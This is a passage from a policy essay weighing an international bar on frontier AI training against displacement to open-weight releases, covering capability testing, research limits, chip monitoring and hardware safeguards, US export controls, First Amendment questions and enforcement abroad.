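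Testers would measure what a release would add by stripping out the model's safeguards and training it further on dangerous tasks, as an attacker might. They would then compare it with the best model already available. Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably pass if judged by Moonshot's own hacking test, because DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored higher. A model would fail if it were better at designing viruses than any published model, even if it were safer overall.

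Even an imperfect test could help a good deal. In the earlier example, ten firms each had a 10 percent chance of publishing a record-setting model with dangerous abilities, and the chance that all ten avoided this mistake was 35 percent. If a test caught four out of five such mistakes, the chance that all ten avoided it would rise to 82 percent.

Testing would delay useful releases and cost small developers more in proportion to their income. It could also fail if testers missed an ability that users later discovered, or if someone leaked the weights, as happened with Meta's first Llama model. The United States has so far done the opposite by exempting American open-weight models from its voluntary review, as Hess reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026).

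### Limits on research

The claim that displaced researchers would make open-weight models more capable is weaker if the bar also limits research. Scher and colleagues warn that without such limits, better algorithms would force inspectors to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary consumer computers could become dangerous.

The draft would divide restricted research into work that governments monitor and work that they prohibit. Governments could not allow anyone to fund, teach, host or publish prohibited work. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The draft cites the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists, as a precedent for offering incentives as well as penalties.

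Such limits might miss a small group working on a new kind of AI that needs little hardware. The limits would also fail if existing models could do the research themselves. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues did not think models were clearly capable of this, but they warned that monitoring how people use models would become harder as models improved.

### Monitoring of chips

Monitoring limits what an excluded firm can do with its hardware. Under the MIRI draft, governments would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving them. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

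A high cap is much easier to enforce this way than a low one. At the speed the draft assumes, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about four months, while a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about 12 days. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s would be easy to find. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

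Inspectors would also see a good deal of commercially sensitive information, since developers would have to show them all the training code and data for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Even perfect chip monitoring would not stop a firm from posting the weights of a permitted model, because uploading a file takes no AI chips.

### Safeguards built into chips

Gomes wants to build some of this monitoring into the hardware. One proposal, FlexHEG, would put a tamper-proof enclosure around an AI chip and add a second processor to check that the chip follows agreed rules. It could confirm that a training run stayed below a cap without revealing anything else about the model.

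Gomes suggests three rules to start with:

- Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- Models trained with about as much computation as today's frontier models run only in registered installations, which prevents unauthorised copying.
- Chips check in with an authority at intervals and lose some of their abilities if they fail to do so.

The signed records would help governments enforce a training cap. The rule on registered installations would do more to prevent displacement, because a developer could not let people run its largest models wherever they liked. This rule would restrict how people deploy models, although Gomes writes that the rules would not. It would also conflict with Gomes's aim of wide access to open weights if it covered models that poorer countries wanted to run.

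These safeguards would take years to spread, and governments would need the cooperation of the few companies that design and make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms secure enough to withstand a capable state. Older chips would stay in use after that, and anyone could run published weights on them. Gomes notes that existing systems for running models in protected hardware rely mainly on general-purpose processors, and in one set of tests graphics chips were on average 12 times faster. A record of large training runs would also miss the brief training that removes a model's refusals.

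### A high cap and a wider bar compared

The table compares a bar on only the largest training runs, based on Intelsat for AGI, with a wider bar based on the MIRI draft.

| Term | High cap only | Wider bar |
|---|---|---|
| Largest new model | 10^27 FLOP without approval | 10^24 FLOP, with some exceptions |
| Smaller runs | No conditions | Approval needed from 10^22 FLOP |
| Research on better training methods | Legal | Monitored or prohibited |
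| Chips | Member countries may buy the most advanced | Larger groups only in monitored facilities |
| Publishing permitted models | No rule | No explicit rule, but inspectors can refuse a run |
| Frontier training | Joint project | Nobody, at least at first |
| Countries outside | Lose AI-related trade if they exceed the cap | Cannot buy AI chips from members |

The high cap frees fewer resources than the wider bar, since firms can keep most of their present business, but the displaced work can produce much stronger models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the high cap frees 40 units and 20 percent of them move to open-weight work, where each unit adds 0.04 in misuse harm. Those 8 units add 0.32 in total. Suppose the wider bar frees 100 units, of which 10 percent move, and each adds 0.005. Those 10 units add 0.05 in total. More work moves under the wider bar, but it does less than a sixth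 of the harm. With 8 units displaced under the high cap and 10 under the wider bar, the high cap would do more harm if each of its units was more than 1.25 times as harmful.

A low cap alone would not keep that advantage for long. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, in about six years a run of 10^24 FLOP will match what 10^27 FLOP can produce today. At tenfold a year, it will take three years. The research limits are meant to slow this progress. If they cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold, it would take about 38 years.

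The wider bar also gives governments some control over publication. American and Chinese inspectors could each refuse to approve a run or demand changes to it, so they could probably turn down a developer who planned to publish a dangerous model. They would have no such power over runs below 10^22 FLOP or over models that already exist.

### Objections to the wider bar

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that tracks researchers and monitors training runs. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because the first group to control a superintelligence, which could be as small as one to ten people, might gain overwhelming power. They suggest international oversight, narrow legal powers and transparency as protections against abuse.

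This reply is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is a real near-term prospect. Anyone who doubts that would see lasting surveillance of scientists for little benefit. The reply also does not answer the objection about scientific freedom. A mathematician who finds a cheaper way to train models could break the law by teaching it, even if the method would also help hospitals. The draft protects research on particular applications, but many improvements in AI are useful for almost everything.

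The high cap concentrates power in a different way. MacAskill lists the concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks of a centralised project. Under the Intelsat plan, the United States would have enough votes to decide most questions alone. As a check, leaders of all the founding members could shut down the project's data centres, and the model's encrypted weights would be split among them if technically possible.

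Under the MIRI draft, nobody would at first have a frontier model to misuse, but the United States and China would be in charge of everyone else's research. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, and each could veto decisions. If a joint project later operated under these rules, the same governments could control the best models and decide what potential competitors could study. A high cap gives a project less power over its competitors.

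### What American law can reach

American export controls generally do not apply to publicly available software and technology. The January 2025 rule, since rescinded, exempted open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. Kimi K3.1 Pro was probably trained with about a ninth of that, so the rule would not have covered it even if Moonshot had been American and kept the weights private.

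In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is one. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a rule on foreign data centres that rent out American chips. Under the rule, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. This requirement can make the next model harder to train but doesn't affect weights already on the internet.

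Controls on the weights themselves have many critics. The Just Security article predicts that export limits on open models would be porous and ineffective. Another Just Security article says that export controls can buy time but are unlikely to succeed when developers on every continent adapt and share models.

Requiring developers to get a licence before publishing would raise a First Amendment question, because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people seek official permission to publish. In the encryption disputes of the 1990s, programmers argued that computer code was speech. A federal appeals court agreed in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* in 1999, but later withdrew the decision, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could rehear the case. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

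Model weights are a harder case than source code. People write source code partly for others to read, while weights are produced by training and nobody can read them in the same way, though researchers do publish them for others to study. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. Those protections could follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and seek prompt review by a judge. A licence for weights with similar safeguards would be slower and more expensive to run, but more likely to survive in court.

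Restrictions on research are also legally uncertain. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the American legal doctrine that some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the doctrine was constitutional, which makes the precedent weak.

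If a ban on publication survived in court, the government could enforce it against known American developers, websites that host weights and companies that sell access to published models. But it could hardly find everyone with a private copy. A ban would therefore work best before the first release, when one company holds the weights and has a lot to lose. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it uses. Countries that run open-weight models on their own computers would lose a source of new models.

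Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* says the greatest potential threat to that leadership is policies that impede domestic open-weight developers. The threat is serious for a country acting alone. It is smaller under an agreement that also binds the country's main competitors, though American companies could still lose customers to developers in countries that stayed outside.

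### Countries outside the agreement

An excluded firm might move abroad to continue frontier training or to publish models that its own government would not license. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they think the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. A firm that moved its experienced staff to a country without enforcement could shorten that time.

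Control over chips is the best defence against frontier training abroad. Under the MIRI draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-member countries. In extreme cases they could sabotage or attack facilities, which could start a war. Finke assumes controls might fail and proposes letting members leave the agreement with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to build one.

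The November chip rule shows how governments could extend such controls to companies that move. It applies according to where a customer or its parent company is headquartered, even if the data centre is in another country. A bar could use the same test, so that a firm which moved its headquarters outside the agreement lost access to chips in member countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because they might be diverted. But companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the same exemption. A bar that copied this exemption would let a barred American firm build a large data centre in Malaysia. To prevent that, the bar would need to drop the exemption or put those data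 centres under the cap as well.

Publication is harder for other countries to control. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs so few chips that many countries could host one, and a model posted in any of them is available everywhere. MacAskill's trade penalties would not help, because a country could avoid them by staying below 10^27 FLOP, whatever its companies publish. China's position matters most. It has proposed limits on AI exports but, according to The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), is not shutting off its open models for now.

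Firms have little reason to move under a high cap with no publication rule, because they can publish at home. A strict publication rule could drive some abroad, but large companies would struggle to leave their customers, data centres and staff, and a small team that left would need chips and money. In its first years, the rule would probably stop more releases than it pushed abroad, because the strongest permitted models would come from large, established firms.

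### An objection to any bar, or a reason to widen it

Critics can argue that displacement weakens the case for every bar. A high cap leaves firms free to publish dangerous models, and any rule to prevent this would add surveillance, legal trouble or dependence on foreign governments. Supporters who present the bar as a narrow rule for five to ten companies would then have to defend laboratory inspections and limits on publishing. If no democracy would accept the only effective version, the promised benefits of the narrow version count for little.

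Supporters can answer that displacement shows only that the bar must also cover publication. Scher and colleagues use the same reasoning to add research limits to a training cap. Requiring a licence to publish the strongest permitted models would reduce the added misuse and keep the bar's benefits at the frontier. It would also be much less intrusive than the full MIRI draft, because it would apply to a few finished models and would not require officials to follow researchers' careers.

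The supporters have the better argument where governments can enforce such a licence. The critics' case is stronger if courts strike it down or if equally capable models keep arriving from abroad, though with such foreign models available, an excluded firm's release would also add less harm. A government that thought the misuse risk serious enough could also adopt the licence without barring firms from frontier training.

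In either case, if governments announced the bar a year before the licence took effect, firms would have a year in which to publish. A pending restriction prompted Zimmermann to release PGP early, and it could prompt firms to do the same. Governments that wanted both rules would have to start the licence before the bar or at the same time.
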